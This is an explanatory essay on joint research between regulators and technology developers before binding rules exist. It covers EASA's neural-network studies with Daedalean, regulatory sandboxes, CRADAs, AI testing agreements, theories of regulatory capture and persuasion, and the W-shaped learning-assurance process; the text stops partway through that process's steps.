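# Joint research between regulators and developers before AI rules exist

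## What joint research before regulation is and what forms it takes

Joint research between regulators and developers is technical work that a public agency and a firm plan or carry out together before binding rules for the technology exist. The firm builds the technology, and the agency will often have to regulate that firm later. Agencies have worked this way in aviation, medical devices and finance, and government AI institutes now do so with the companies that build the most capable AI models.

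In July 2019, for example, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up that builds autopilot software, began a ten-month study of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes largely from training data. Daedalean wanted to use them on board aircraft, for instance to guide a landing from camera images, but no rule specified what evidence would show that a network was safe enough. EASA's experts and the company's engineers therefore worked through the landing system together and published most of what they wrote. A second study, on spotting other aircraft, ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Its report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), has a disclaimer that its contents are not binding advice and should not lead anyone to expect a later approval.

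### The knowledge gap and the timing problem

A developer nearly always knows more about a new product than the agency does, because it holds the training data, the test logs and the record of designs that failed. The gap is widest for AI systems that firms use only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which an agency needs facts about a system's computing power, capabilities and uses to show that the law covers it, but can compel those facts only after showing that it does. New York eases the problem by requiring large frontier developers to file disclosure statements with the state every two years. California's law has no such register. Even from a good register, an agency can learn who is building what, but very little about how the systems fail. Joint research, done with the developer's consent, is one way to learn about those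 failures.

The other difficulty is timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In his example, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but could not have foreseen the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the two problems are hard to separate because a technology's effects become visible only as firms deploy it and scale it up, which also entrenches it. Policymakers face the same dilemma over AI, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it the "evidence dilemma" in *International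 AI Safety Report 2026*. Acting early can lock in measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

Joint research could provide some of the evidence earlier, while developers can still change the product. How much it can provide early depends on the type of harm. A study of a landing system can measure how often its network misreads a runway. A similar study of one car in 1908 might have found weak brakes, but it would not have shown that widespread car use would cause smog.

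A study with one developer, built around that developer's product, also has a less obvious limit. Researchers can use it to learn what evidence would make the design acceptable, but it is badly suited to showing whether a different design would have been better. Genus and Stirling worry more broadly that attention goes to how to introduce the technology established firms already favour, rather than to the choice between technologies. They complain that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge's dilemma far more than they engage with his remedies, which included keeping several technical options open and making experts less dogmatic.

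### Five forms

A *joint technical study* is a time-limited project in which an agency and a developer analyse or test a technology and write up the method and findings. EASA runs such studies under an innovation partnership contract (IPC), a paid contract for ideas that existing rules do not yet fit. Among the expected results, EASA's *Innovation Services* page lists a feasibility assessment and a first set of draft policies and plans for changing the regulations.

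A *regulatory sandbox* is a programme in which selected firms test products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with some requirements relaxed. The idea came to British finance through a report by the government's chief scientific adviser. According to the UK government case study *Science advice driving innovation* (2025), the Chancellor then gave the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) the job of building a system for testing new products without threatening financial stability or consumer protection.

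In an *oversight pilot*, a regulator tests a new regulatory procedure of its own on real firms or products to see whether it works. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, tried assessing makers of medical software as organisations, whereas it usually reviews their devices one at a time.

In an *industry consortium*, a public agency brings many organisations into one research programme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, announced one for AI safety in 2023 with more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, widened its aims to include innovation and adoption, and set up six task groups. NIST does not regulate AI firms, so this joint research involves the rule-maker only indirectly.

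An *AI testing agreement* is a voluntary agreement that gives a government institute access to a developer's models for evaluation and research, often before public release. The American institute is the Commerce Department's testing centre, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations and signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Access depends on governments as well as firms. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* relayed a report that Washington had dropped its request that American developers withhold unreleased models from the British institute.

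The table gives the usual arrangement for each form; individual contracts differ.

| Form | Who pays | Who owns the results | Is any law relaxed? | Is the regulator bound? | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership contract or joint technical study (EASA and Daedalean) | The developer, by the hour | The developer held all rights in the report | No | No | A public version, with confidential parts held back |
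| Regulatory sandbox | The firm funds its test, the agency its supervision | The firm keeps its product and data | Sometimes, for the test | Only by the terms it grants that firm | General lessons; product data mostly stay private |
| Oversight pilot | Each side bears its own costs | The agency keeps the method, the firm its product | Usually not | No; it can drop the method | The agency's account of the trial |
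| Industry consortium (NIST) | Members contribute expertise, data or models; NIST cannot fund them | Each party can own what its staff invent | No | No | Draft standards, templates and measurement methods |
| AI testing agreement (CAISI) | No payment terms announced | No ownership terms announced | No | No | Varies; some tested models remain unreleased |

Outside the sandbox, the regulator promises nothing. This leaves the agency free to refuse a product later, but a developer can pay for a year of study and get no assurance. Ownership and publication terms also affect who can use the results. Daedalean holds the rights to the 2024 report, so reproducing more than short citations requires the company's written consent. For confidentiality, the first public version left out an appendix on whether graphics processors could meet existing hardware guidance. EASA's web page for the study (2024)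 records that Daedalean released it in January 2024, more than two years after the project ended. Competitors with the same question could not use the findings until then.

### The American legal instrument

In the United States, the general contract for this kind of work is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Congress created it in 1986, and its terms are in section 3710a of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. A federal laboratory and an outside party, such as a company or a university, agree on a specified piece of research. Both may contribute staff, equipment and facilities. The partner may also pay the laboratory, but not the other way round. The law treats CRADAs as separate from procurement, in which the government buys something. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for US defence buyers, notes that CRADAs can cover testing, evaluation and demonstration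 as well as research, so an agreement to test a product before release could take this form. Each member of NIST's consortium already has to sign a CRADA.

A company keeps title to what its employees invent and normally gives the government a free licence to use it. For inventions by laboratory staff, the company can choose an exclusive licence in an agreed field. The laboratory may not disclose the partner's trade secrets. It may also exempt commercially sensitive results of the joint work from freedom-of-information requests and withhold them for up to five years, which is longer than the useful life of most AI models.

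The statute also lets a laboratory use the partner's money to hire people for the project, outside the agency's normal limits on staff numbers, so a developer can pay the salaries of the officials who study its product. However, agencies must review their conduct rules for conflicts of interest and keep a record of every agreement. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009) page adds that an agreement must present no conflict for the institute or its research staff. These are real safeguards, but Congress wrote the law to move inventions from federal laboratories into American industry. Most of its clauses concern licences and patents. None requires a laboratory to publish its findings or pass them to the officials who write rules, so an agency that wants either must negotiate for it.

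### Where joint research stops

Public consultation invites anyone affected to comment on an agency's draft. Joint research usually starts earlier and is open only to those who have something to study. In practice the two can overlap. The aviation news outlet AIN (2021) reported that the Daedalean findings formed part of EASA's proposed guidance on machine learning, which EASA opened for consultation in April 2021. Cima and colleagues describe the drafting and the second study as parallel activities that each benefited from the other. By the time outsiders could comment, Daedalean had been working with the agency for most of two years. Other firms had also contributed, which reduced Daedalean's advantage but did not remove it.

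Standards committees negotiate a text that a whole industry can follow, and research may supply them with material. For example, one of the NIST consortium's task groups writes "zero drafts", preliminary standards that it will submit to the private sector's standards process. Certification is a decision about a single product under existing rules, and it comes later than research. On EASA's nine-step readiness scale, the agency gets to know the technology at step one and has a first draft of rules by step six, with help from partnership contracts among other things. It certifies a product only at step eight. Enforcement is compulsory, whereas developers choose whether to join each research project. The same agency may do both, so a sensible agreement settles beforehand what happens if the research uncovers a breach of the law.

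### Capture and legitimacy

Capture is the steady bending of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. The usual source for this definition is the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. Their full wording, given in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, adds that the bending must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". That condition is too strict for joint research. After months of working with a developer, an agency's engineers may come to see a problem as the developer sees it, without anybody having intended it. The rules would still bend, so the broader definition, without the condition about intent and action, is more useful here.

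Either version needs some idea of what the public interest is. Engstrom (2013) points out that a charge of capture also depends on a difficult counterfactual, which for joint research is what the agency would have done without the firm. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statutes Congress has passed as a yardstick for the public interest. This works tolerably for aviation, where EASA has a settled duty to protect safety even when it has no rule about neural networks, but poorly for frontier AI in places where the legislature has yet to decide what it wants. Asking the participants doesn't settle the question either. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* (2022) used data from 41 US Food and Drug Administration rules and guidance documents and found that interest groups in the same rulemaking disagreed about whether industry had captured it, even when given a common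 definition.

Legitimacy consists of the grounds on which people outside the collaboration can accept its results and the rules built on them: a published method, disclosed payments, a chance to object, and a repeat of the test by someone with no stake in it. An honest study can lack all of these. The details can be awkward, as NIST's consortium shows. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may publicly describe their role only in set wording, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products there. This stops a firm from advertising its membership as a seal of approval. But members must also submit opinion articles to NIST for clearance, which would include any that criticize a task group's work.

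Legitimacy depends on independence from government as well as from industry. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) said in November 2026 that officials at CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An outsider who trusted the centre to resist developers might still wonder whether it could publish a finding the government disliked.

### Four measures of success

Joint research can succeed in four ways. It can produce knowledge about the technology, preferably in a form that others can check. It can lead to better rules than the agency would have written alone. It can also lead to products that fail less often in use, or bring products to market sooner or more cheaply.

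Success on one of these counts is weak evidence of success on the others. In the first year of the British sandbox, 41 of 146 applications went through to testing. The FCA concluded that the sandbox had cut the time and cost of reaching the market, helped firms to raise money, and let its staff build safeguards into new products. Most of these findings concern market entry. The safeguards bear on safety, but their inclusion does not show that fewer customers were harmed. CAISI's evaluations inform the government and may lead a developer to improve a model voluntarily, so a product can become safer without a new rule, though the public can check little of this. The first Daedalean study gave EASA a published method and a basis for guidance, though EASA noted that the work rested on certain assumptions and a single use case.

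Speed and safety can also conflict. A study that uncovers a serious flaw will delay the product, but it may be the most valuable study an agency ever runs. If the agency's managers measure only how quickly firms reach the market, they will count that study as a failure, and the staff who ran it will have a reason to look less hard for flaws next time.

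## Theory: what a regulator gains and risks by learning from the firms it will regulate

The easiest way for an agency to learn about a new technology is to ask the firms building it. Whether it should believe a firm's answer depends on what the firm stands to gain from it.

### When a firm's word is enough

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator that must approve or prohibit an innovation whose effects only the firms understand. An incumbent dominates the existing market. The other firms are entrants, which earn nothing unless the regulator approves the innovation. If it does, the firm with the best new product takes the whole market. The regulator does not care who wins, but it bears an extra loss if the winning product is bad enough to do harm. Firms can only make recommendations, without proof and at no cost, which economists call cheap talk.

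If the incumbent is the only innovator, the regulator can follow its advice. The firm already has a profitable product, so it recommends the innovation only when the new product would be better, which is also what the regulator wants. Competition makes the firms' advice less useful. An entrant recommends approval whenever it would win the new market, even with a harmful product, so the regulator learns nothing about quality from its advice. The incumbent never recommends a harmful innovation, but it also doesn't recommend a good one if a rival would win the market. With ten equally capable firms, the incumbent has the best product only one time in ten. If the regulator would otherwise prohibit the innovation, each extra competitor therefore makes approval less likely, even though the best product on offer keeps improving, and the regulator would do better to give the incumbent a monopoly.

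This odd conclusion depends partly on the assumption that firms with nothing to gain stay silent. In another solution of the same model, every firm tells the truth, and with three or more firms the regulator can spot a lone liar. Callander and Li set that solution aside as unrealistic. They may be right about lobbyists, but perhaps less so about engineers, who might correct a competitor even with nothing to gain.

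Callander and Li's model leaves out hard evidence, which is an important limit when applying it to joint research. It excludes innovations that firms can test on a small scale or whose results they can show to the regulator. A joint study is an attempt to move a technology into that group. Because Daedalean was an entrant, EASA could have learned little from its assurances but could learn something from measured error rates. Even hard evidence can miss harms that come with wide use. The painkiller OxyContin passed its clinical trials and still helped start an epidemic of addiction.

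### Collaboration as a way of writing rules

Legal scholars and political scientists make a broader case for firms and agencies to work out the rules together as well as the facts. Freeman (1997), in *Collaborative Governance in the Administrative State*, argued that most reformers of American regulation focused on limiting officials' discretion and missed the worst weaknesses in how agencies write, apply and enforce rules. She wanted participants to solve problems jointly, treat solutions as provisional and share responsibility for them. Ansell and Gash (2008), in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice*, reviewed 137 cases in which agencies and private parties sought consensus in a common forum. Cooperation tended to reinforce itself when the forum concentrated on "small wins", which deepened trust, commitment and shared understanding. A ten-month study of one landing system is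 about the right size to provide such a win.

Experimentalist governance is the closest theoretical fit. In *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2011) define it as a process in which central and local bodies first agree on provisional goals and ways to measure progress. The local bodies then pursue the goals by their own methods, report their results and compare them, and everyone uses the comparison to revise the goals. The approach suits problems where nobody can fix the aims and methods in advance, such as EASA's problem with neural networks. In *Experimentalist governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin count air-traffic safety among the successful examples.

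All of these theories, however, depend on many participants. Freeman asks for broad participation, Ansell and Gash studied collective forums, and regulators in an experimentalist regime learn by comparing several attempts. A contract between one agency and one developer allows joint problem-solving and provisional answers, but provides no second attempt to compare with the first. Ansell and Gash also treat a shared understanding between agency and firm as a sign that collaboration is working, while a scholar of regulatory capture may see it as the first sign of capture.

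### Persuasion through testing

A joint study gives the regulator test results instead of a firm's assurances, but someone still has to design the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much the designer can gain from that choice, using the example of a prosecutor who chooses the investigation and a judge who knows exactly why he chose it. The same calculation applies when a firm designs the test and a regulator acts on the results.

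Suppose that 30 out of every 100 products are safe and that neither the regulator nor the firm knows which. The regulator approves a product if it believes the chance of safety is at least 0.5, so without a test it refuses everything. The firm designs a test that every safe product passes and that unsafe products pass with probability 3/7. All 30 safe products pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A product that passes therefore has a 0.5 chance of being safe, which just meets the regulator's threshold. The regulator approves 60 products, half of them unsafe, even though it understands the test, knows the firm's motive and reasons correctly.

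In general, if a share p of products is safe and the regulator approves a product only when it believes the chance that the product is safe is at least t, where t is greater than p, the firm's best test passes unsafe products with probability p(1 − t) / ((1 − p)t). The regulator then approves a share p / t of all products. The table gives the results per 100 products. A decision counts as right if the regulator approves a safe product or refuses an unsafe one.

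| Arrangement | Chance that an unsafe product passes | Approved | Approved but unsafe | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test, regulator refuses everything | – | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Firm designs the test, threshold 0.5 | 3/7 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Firm designs the test, regulator commits to 0.75 | 1/7 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Regulator chooses a fully revealing test | 0 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

If the regulator minds both kinds of mistake equally, it gains nothing from the firm's test at a threshold of 0.5. It gets 70 decisions right, the same number as if it had refused everything, and all the benefit goes to the firm.

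Committing to an approval threshold of 0.75 helps the regulator a great deal, but only if the firm believes the commitment. A regulator whose real threshold is 0.5 would rather approve a product with a 0.6 chance of being safe than reject it, and a firm that expects this will design its test for 0.5. Joint research before rules exist usually happens before the agency has bound itself to anything.

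A regulator might then want to demand near-certainty, but the firm may not pay for such a strict test. Suppose the test costs the firm 35% of what approval is worth to it. With a threshold of 0.75, the firm has a 40% chance of approval and will pay. A fully revealing test lowers that chance to 30%, so the firm will not pay, and the regulator goes back to refusing everything.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study this problem with evidence that accumulates over time. The firm pays for the research and can give up whenever the results look poor. They compare three arrangements and match them to stages in American drug regulation. At first, a firm could decide when it had enough evidence and ask the regulator to approve or reject the drug. A 1938 law, passed after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, let the Food and Drug Administration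 (FDA) keep asking for more evidence. Amendments in 1962 let the agency fix its standard for approval before research began.

When research is free and delay is harmless, control by the firm puts too many harmful drugs on the market, while a regulator that commits to a standard in advance obtains full information. Realistic costs and delays largely reverse this ranking, because a high standard makes firms abandon good products too early, and a regulator that pays for none of the research tends to set the standard too high. Both sides still do better when the regulator commits to a standard than when it demands more evidence case by case. The best fixed standard is somewhat more lenient than the one a regulator would reach through repeated demands, which gives the firm a reason to continue its research. This ranking counts the firm's profit as part of social welfare. Anyone who gives profit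 less weight will want a stricter regulator, though patients also lose when a firm abandons a good drug.

Real joint studies break several assumptions behind the numbers in the table. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both sides start with the same beliefs and that the firm cannot distort or conceal results. But a developer has usually run private tests first. If it knows its network fails in fog, it can propose a study in clear weather and still report every result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow also rule out payments between the parties, which both EASA's contracts and American CRADAs allow.

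The model also assumes that the firm designs the test alone, but in a joint study the agency's engineers can insist on including the foggy runway. This is probably the best theoretical argument for joint research, and it depends on the agency having engineers who know which conditions to test.

The model also assumes that no product reaches the market without approval. It gives developers no reason to run an informative test if they may release a product without approval, as they may with most frontier AI systems. Developers who sign voluntary testing agreements must therefore have some other motive, such as free expertise, reputation or influence over future rules.

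The threshold in the model is fixed from the start, but joint research before regulation helps to decide what it will be. Without anyone falsifying anything, months of work with a developer could lead an agency to settle for 0.6 when it would otherwise have required 0.75. It would then approve 50 products out of 100 instead of 40, and unsafe approvals would double from 10 to 20.

### How firms can move the threshold

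In the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a few firms with large stakes organise more easily than millions of consumers with small ones. The firms' advantage is greatest in the long, dull stage when agencies write detailed rules. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, quotes the head of the American derivatives regulator as saying in 2011 that large institutions and corporations probably accounted for over 90% of his agency's 475 recent meetings on new rules.

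Stigler expected firms to want rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken the rules or their enforcement. A developer in a joint study could want a demanding standard that matches its own design or a vague one that is easy to meet. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, expects early entrants to lobby for standards that suit their technology, which pushes later firms to copy them and leaves other approaches untried. He describes what amounts to a political form of the Collingridge dilemma, a race in which policymakers learn about a technology as it grows while its makers gain the power to block new rules. Joint research might help policymakers learn faster, but it also gives early firms access to the agency sooner.

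Firms can also influence a regulator less visibly, by controlling the information it receives. Kwak describes work by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner on firms that overwhelm an agency with complex material, knowing that the law obliges it to consider every submission. In a joint study, the more common danger is that the agency receives too little information, because the developer decides which logs to share. Both tactics work best on an agency that cannot review the material sceptically. A study that trains the agency's staff reduces this risk, even if the developer supplies the data.

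Kwak writes mainly about what he calls cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's worldview without being bribed or threatened. He names three influences. People trust those they see as members of their own group, defer to those with higher status, and avoid upsetting those they meet regularly. His evidence comes mostly from experiments. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than they trusted other trainees. Players researchers had labelled "stars", supposedly for their performance in a trivia quiz, received better offers in a bargaining game. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when productive colleagues sat behind them and could see them, if they often shared shifts with those colleagues.

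None of these people were regulators, and a bargaining game is very different from setting a safety standard. Group loyalty can also work against industry. Kwak suggests that officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency resist polluters partly because they joined to protect the environment. Still, a joint study combines all three influences: a common project, a partner whose engineers may be better paid and better known, and months of meetings. Kwak also quotes Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who suggest that regulators cooperate with firms because they want "a conflict-free work life".

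Movement between jobs strengthens these ties. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists. The usual worry is that an official will go easy on a future employer. Kwak points out that frequent moves also affect officials who never intend to leave, because they end up dealing with former colleagues. An agency studying a new technology can hardly avoid this, since most people who understand the technology have worked for a developer or could soon do so. A ban on hiring them would protect the agency's independence but deprive it of the expertise it needs to design good tests.

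Dependence on firms for access matters most where research is voluntary. A regulator with legal powers can demand data, but an institute working under a testing agreement needs the developer to agree again next time. Carpenter and Moss mention models in which firms deter a well-meaning regulator by threatening political or legal retaliation. The prospect of losing access could have the same effect, even if no firm made a threat. Dependence on firms for money has a worse record. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and it appears to have courted them with promises of light regulation. According to Kwak, it let one lender, IndyMac, backdate new capital to look sounder than it was. EASA also charges fees for its partnership contracts, but developers cannot take their aircraft to a rival European agency, so it has less reason to court them with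 light regulation.

### What would prove capture

Because these mechanisms are plausible, it is easy to see capture everywhere. Carpenter and Moss criticize Stigler and his followers for inferring a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They propose a three-part "gold standard" of proof. Someone alleging capture must first set out a model of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. They must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have caused an appreciable part of the shift. The Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct American airline regulator, comes closest to meeting the standard, but Carpenter and Moss think that even there the proof of the third part is incomplete.

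A case about credit cards shows how hard it is to prove regulatory capture. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees that she said broke state law. During the litigation, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule classifying late fees as interest. That placed them under the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish that the rule harmed the public or that the regulator meant to favor banks. As Kwak concedes, one could reasonably argue that sparing banks fifty sets of fee rules would make credit cheaper, and the agency may simply have thought the statute counted late fees as interest.

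Under the broader definition of capture, a critic no longer has to prove intent but still has to establish Engstrom's counterfactual. Joint research offers an unusual opportunity to do so, because before a study begins the agency can write down what evidence it would require, and outsiders can compare that note with the eventual rule. Official investigators, such as those who examined the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, can also read internal documents.

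The degree of capture matters too. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with none, and strong if the public would be better served by scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely. In the worked example, a regulator that slips from 0.75 to 0.6 is weakly captured. It makes 80 right decisions instead of 90, but a regulator that never tested anything makes only 70. An agency that refuses all contact with developers to protect its independence may therefore end up with worse rules than one that developers have slightly influenced.

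### Adding a third party

Ayres and Braithwaite looked for a way for regulators to cooperate with firms without being captured by them. Their 1991 article on "tripartism" starts from a two-player game in which a firm can comply with the rules or evade them, and an agency can be cooperative or punitive. Both do better with compliance and cooperation than with evasion and punishment, but each can gain in the short run by exploiting the other's good faith. Repeated dealings solve this, because each side can retaliate next time. But a firm also needs repeated dealings to capture an agency. The usual remedies for capture, such as rotating officials or limiting their discretion, also destroy the cooperation.

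Their solution is to bring in a public-interest group, such as a consumer organisation or a trade union. The group receives all the information that the agency has, joins the negotiations, and can take the firm to court on the same terms as the agency. A firm that has won over the agency then gains much less, because the group can see the evasion and act on it. Officials who might ignore a violation also know that the group has the same information they do.

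In the persuasion example, a group that could block approval below 0.75 would have the same effect as a commitment, because the firm would have to design its test to meet that threshold even if the agency would privately accept a lower one. A group that could see the documents but not act on them could only complain, which might help but would change the firm's calculation much less.

Firms can capture the group as well, through donations, jobs or privileged access. Ayres and Braithwaite respond that other groups should be able to compete for its role, which gives them a reason to expose a group that has been captured. This works only if rivals have the necessary skills and stamina. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of hundreds of organisations, was active while Congress debated new banking laws in 2009 and 2010. Kwak notes that when the work moved to the agencies, banks and other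 large companies were far better able to stay involved. Few independent groups may be able to interpret a neural network's test logs, and some of them may rely on developers for funding or access.

A group can also be too strict. If it demands near-certainty and tests are expensive, the firm will stop testing, as in the example where a test costs 35% of the value of approval. Trade secrets are another obstacle. Giving a third party full access would normally require the developer's consent, which the agency would have to obtain in the contract.

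### Predictions

Supporters and critics of joint research both expect officials to understand a developer better after working with it, and often to agree with it more. We therefore can't tell from agreement after a single study whether a regulator has learned or been captured, though we might be able to from a long series of studies. Kamenica and Gentzkow use a basic rule of probability: someone who reasons correctly cannot expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction on average. In the worked example, a pass raises the regulator's belief from 0.3 to 0.5 and a failure lowers it to zero. With 60 passes and 40 failures, the average belief is still 0.3. If an agency comes out of nearly every study more favourable to the technology, it may have started out too pessimistic or seen mainly the good results. If neither is true, it has probably begun to think like its partners.

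Joint research is likely to help most when a test can answer the question and someone else can check the result. Rules that follow a study with one developer are likely to suit that developer's design better than its rivals' designs. Including several competing designs in the study should reduce this bias.

Products that pass a test designed by their maker should fail more often in use than products that pass a test whose pass mark the agency set in advance. A strict pass mark will drive some firms away if testing is expensive, so low participation does not by itself show that a programme has failed. Firms that volunteer will tend to be those that expect to do well, so they may outperform other firms later even if the programme taught them nothing. This selection effect is a serious problem for any simple comparison of participants with other firms.

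The prediction about access is that an institute that needs a developer's consent for access will publish fewer damaging findings about that developer than an agency with legal powers would. This prediction is the hardest to check because outsiders cannot count the findings an institute decides not to publish.

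## Engineering studies and flight tests in aviation

Aviation is a good field in which to test these predictions because EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both studied Daedalean's neural networks with the company, most of the engineering work is public, and EASA has since drafted rules on the same subject.

### What a firm buys from EASA

EASA sells advice under three kinds of contract. The innovation partnership contract, the kind Daedalean signed, is for the least developed ideas. EASA's examples are a large airliner powered by liquid hydrogen and a space-tourism craft that goes up as a balloon and comes down under a steerable parachute. A pre-application contract is for a product that is feasible but that existing rules do not fully cover, such as a single-pilot cockpit. It should produce a draft of the requirements that EASA would later use to certify the product.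 Under a technical advice contract, EASA answers one narrow question, for instance about a new way of testing smoke detectors alongside fire-resistant cargo containers.

All three are voluntary on both sides. EASA can refuse a request, or leave it in what it calls a "waiting room", if the technology is immature or its staff are busy. The work lasts from a few months to several years, and EASA charges by the hour. Because the work takes place outside certification, the contract must state that EASA cannot grant a certificate based on a pre-application contract alone. The firm pays for the regulator's attention and a chance to influence the first draft of the rules.

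EASA places this work on its nine-step Certification Readiness Level scale, which it developed with the CONCERTO research consortium and the EU's Clean Aviation partnership.

| Level | What has happened by this point |
|---|---|
| 1 | EASA knows the technology and how the firm means to use it |
| 2 | Everyone involved agrees on the assumptions about its use and on the safety objectives |
| 3 | EASA knows which main regulations it must change or write |
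| 4 | The main principles for technical standards exist, with a plan for rulemaking |
| 5 | The plan also covers flight operations, crew licensing, maintenance and air traffic management |
| 6 | EASA has the technical knowledge it needs and a first draft of the rules |
| 7 | Mature draft requirements for certification are public, where the product needs them |
| 8 | EASA has certified a product that contains the technology |
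| 9 | The product has proved itself in service |

The scale measures the readiness of both the regulator and the product. A firm with a finished product can still be at level two if nobody has agreed what "safe" means for that product. Daedalean was roughly in that position in 2019.

### Why ordinary software assurance fails

Software for aircraft normally follows a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. The developer breaks each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for each. Reviewers can then trace any requirement to the code that carries it out, and any piece of code back to the requirement behind it. They also check that the tests run all of the code, because code that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for.

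A neural network breaks this chain at both ends. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that developers tend to use networks for exactly those tasks that they cannot break down into detailed requirements. Nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what makes a runway look like a runway. Most of the code is general-purpose arithmetic that would work equally well for recognising other things, and the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. Measuring how much code the tests have exercised is little help either, since a single photograph may run through nearly all of the arithmetic.

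EASA and Daedalean called their approach learning assurance. It is a set of planned steps meant to show, with evidence from the data and the training, that a machine-learning component will perform as required on data it has not seen.

### The two studies with Daedalean

The landing study ended in March 2020 with a 135-page report, of which EASA published 104 pages. The report outlined the steps of learning assurance, examined when a network's performance on known images carries over to new ones, and showed how to include a network in an aircraft's safety assessment. EASA (2021) later said the study had shown that neural networks were feasible in safety-critical uses. This conclusion was about method, and the study mostly set aside the computer that would run the network. A network that performs well in a laboratory may behave differently once engineers have compressed it to fit on an aircraft.

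The traffic study that followed addressed the computer and several other open problems, using the example of a camera system that looks for nearby aircraft, including those that do not broadcast their position. Conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The network draws boxes around possible aircraft and gives its confidence that each object is, say, a helicopter or a drone. Conventional software then links the boxes from successive pictures into tracks. Cima and colleagues preferred a conventional tracker to a machine-learned one because it makes the safety analysis easier.

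They analysed the same system in two roles, advising a pilot and steering a fully autonomous aircraft. If the system misleads a pilot about a real threat without any warning, they class the failure as hazardous, the second most serious category, because the crew may still notice in time. On an autonomous aircraft, they class the same failure as catastrophic, the most serious category. A regulator therefore cannot decide whether a network is safe enough from tests of the network alone, and also needs to know what surrounds it.

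The traffic study also found that a missed aircraft is much harder to explain than a false alarm, though it is usually more dangerous. A pilot can use a zoomed-in picture to confirm that a detected aircraft is real, but a picture of apparently empty sky does little to confirm that no aircraft is there. Visualising what the network responded to can still help with repeated mistakes. Cima and colleagues mention a network that consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters.

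The studies left large gaps. Neither worked out what should happen when a developer retrains a certified network or covered systems that keep learning in flight. Cima and colleagues nevertheless thought the draft guidance and the flexibility of the certification process were enough for firms to submit their first applications.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of the code to tests of the whole aircraft. EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W because a trained neural network needs checking twice, once when training ends and again when it runs on the aircraft's hardware.

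In a later study with the FAA, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) applied the process to Daedalean's landing system. Their paper, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, shows what each step involves.

1. **Set the requirements.** Engineers decide what the network must do and in what conditions. The landing system had to work on hard runways, in daylight and good visibility, from about two nautical miles out.
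2. **Manage the data.** The team collects and labels images, then divides them into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The images should cover the operating conditions in the proportions that the aircraft will meet. When Balduzzi and colleagues divided the possible aircraft positions into 1,000 cells, their images covered about 700. Most of the empty cells were approaches too dangerous to fly for practice. They also needed images of deserts, bad weather and runways wider than 50 metres.
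3. **Plan the learning.** Before training starts, the team chooses its measures of error, the network designs it will try and the way it will pick a winner.
4. **Train the model.** Engineers train several versions, compare them on the validation set and repeat.
5. **Verify the learning.** They run the chosen model on the test set, estimate its performance on unseen data and study its worst mistakes. The test set must play no part in choosing the model, or the estimate will be too flattering.
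6. **Implement the model.** Engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, perhaps by removing some weights or storing them less precisely.
7. **Verify the implemented model.** They check its speed and memory use, and whether the conversion has made it less accurate.
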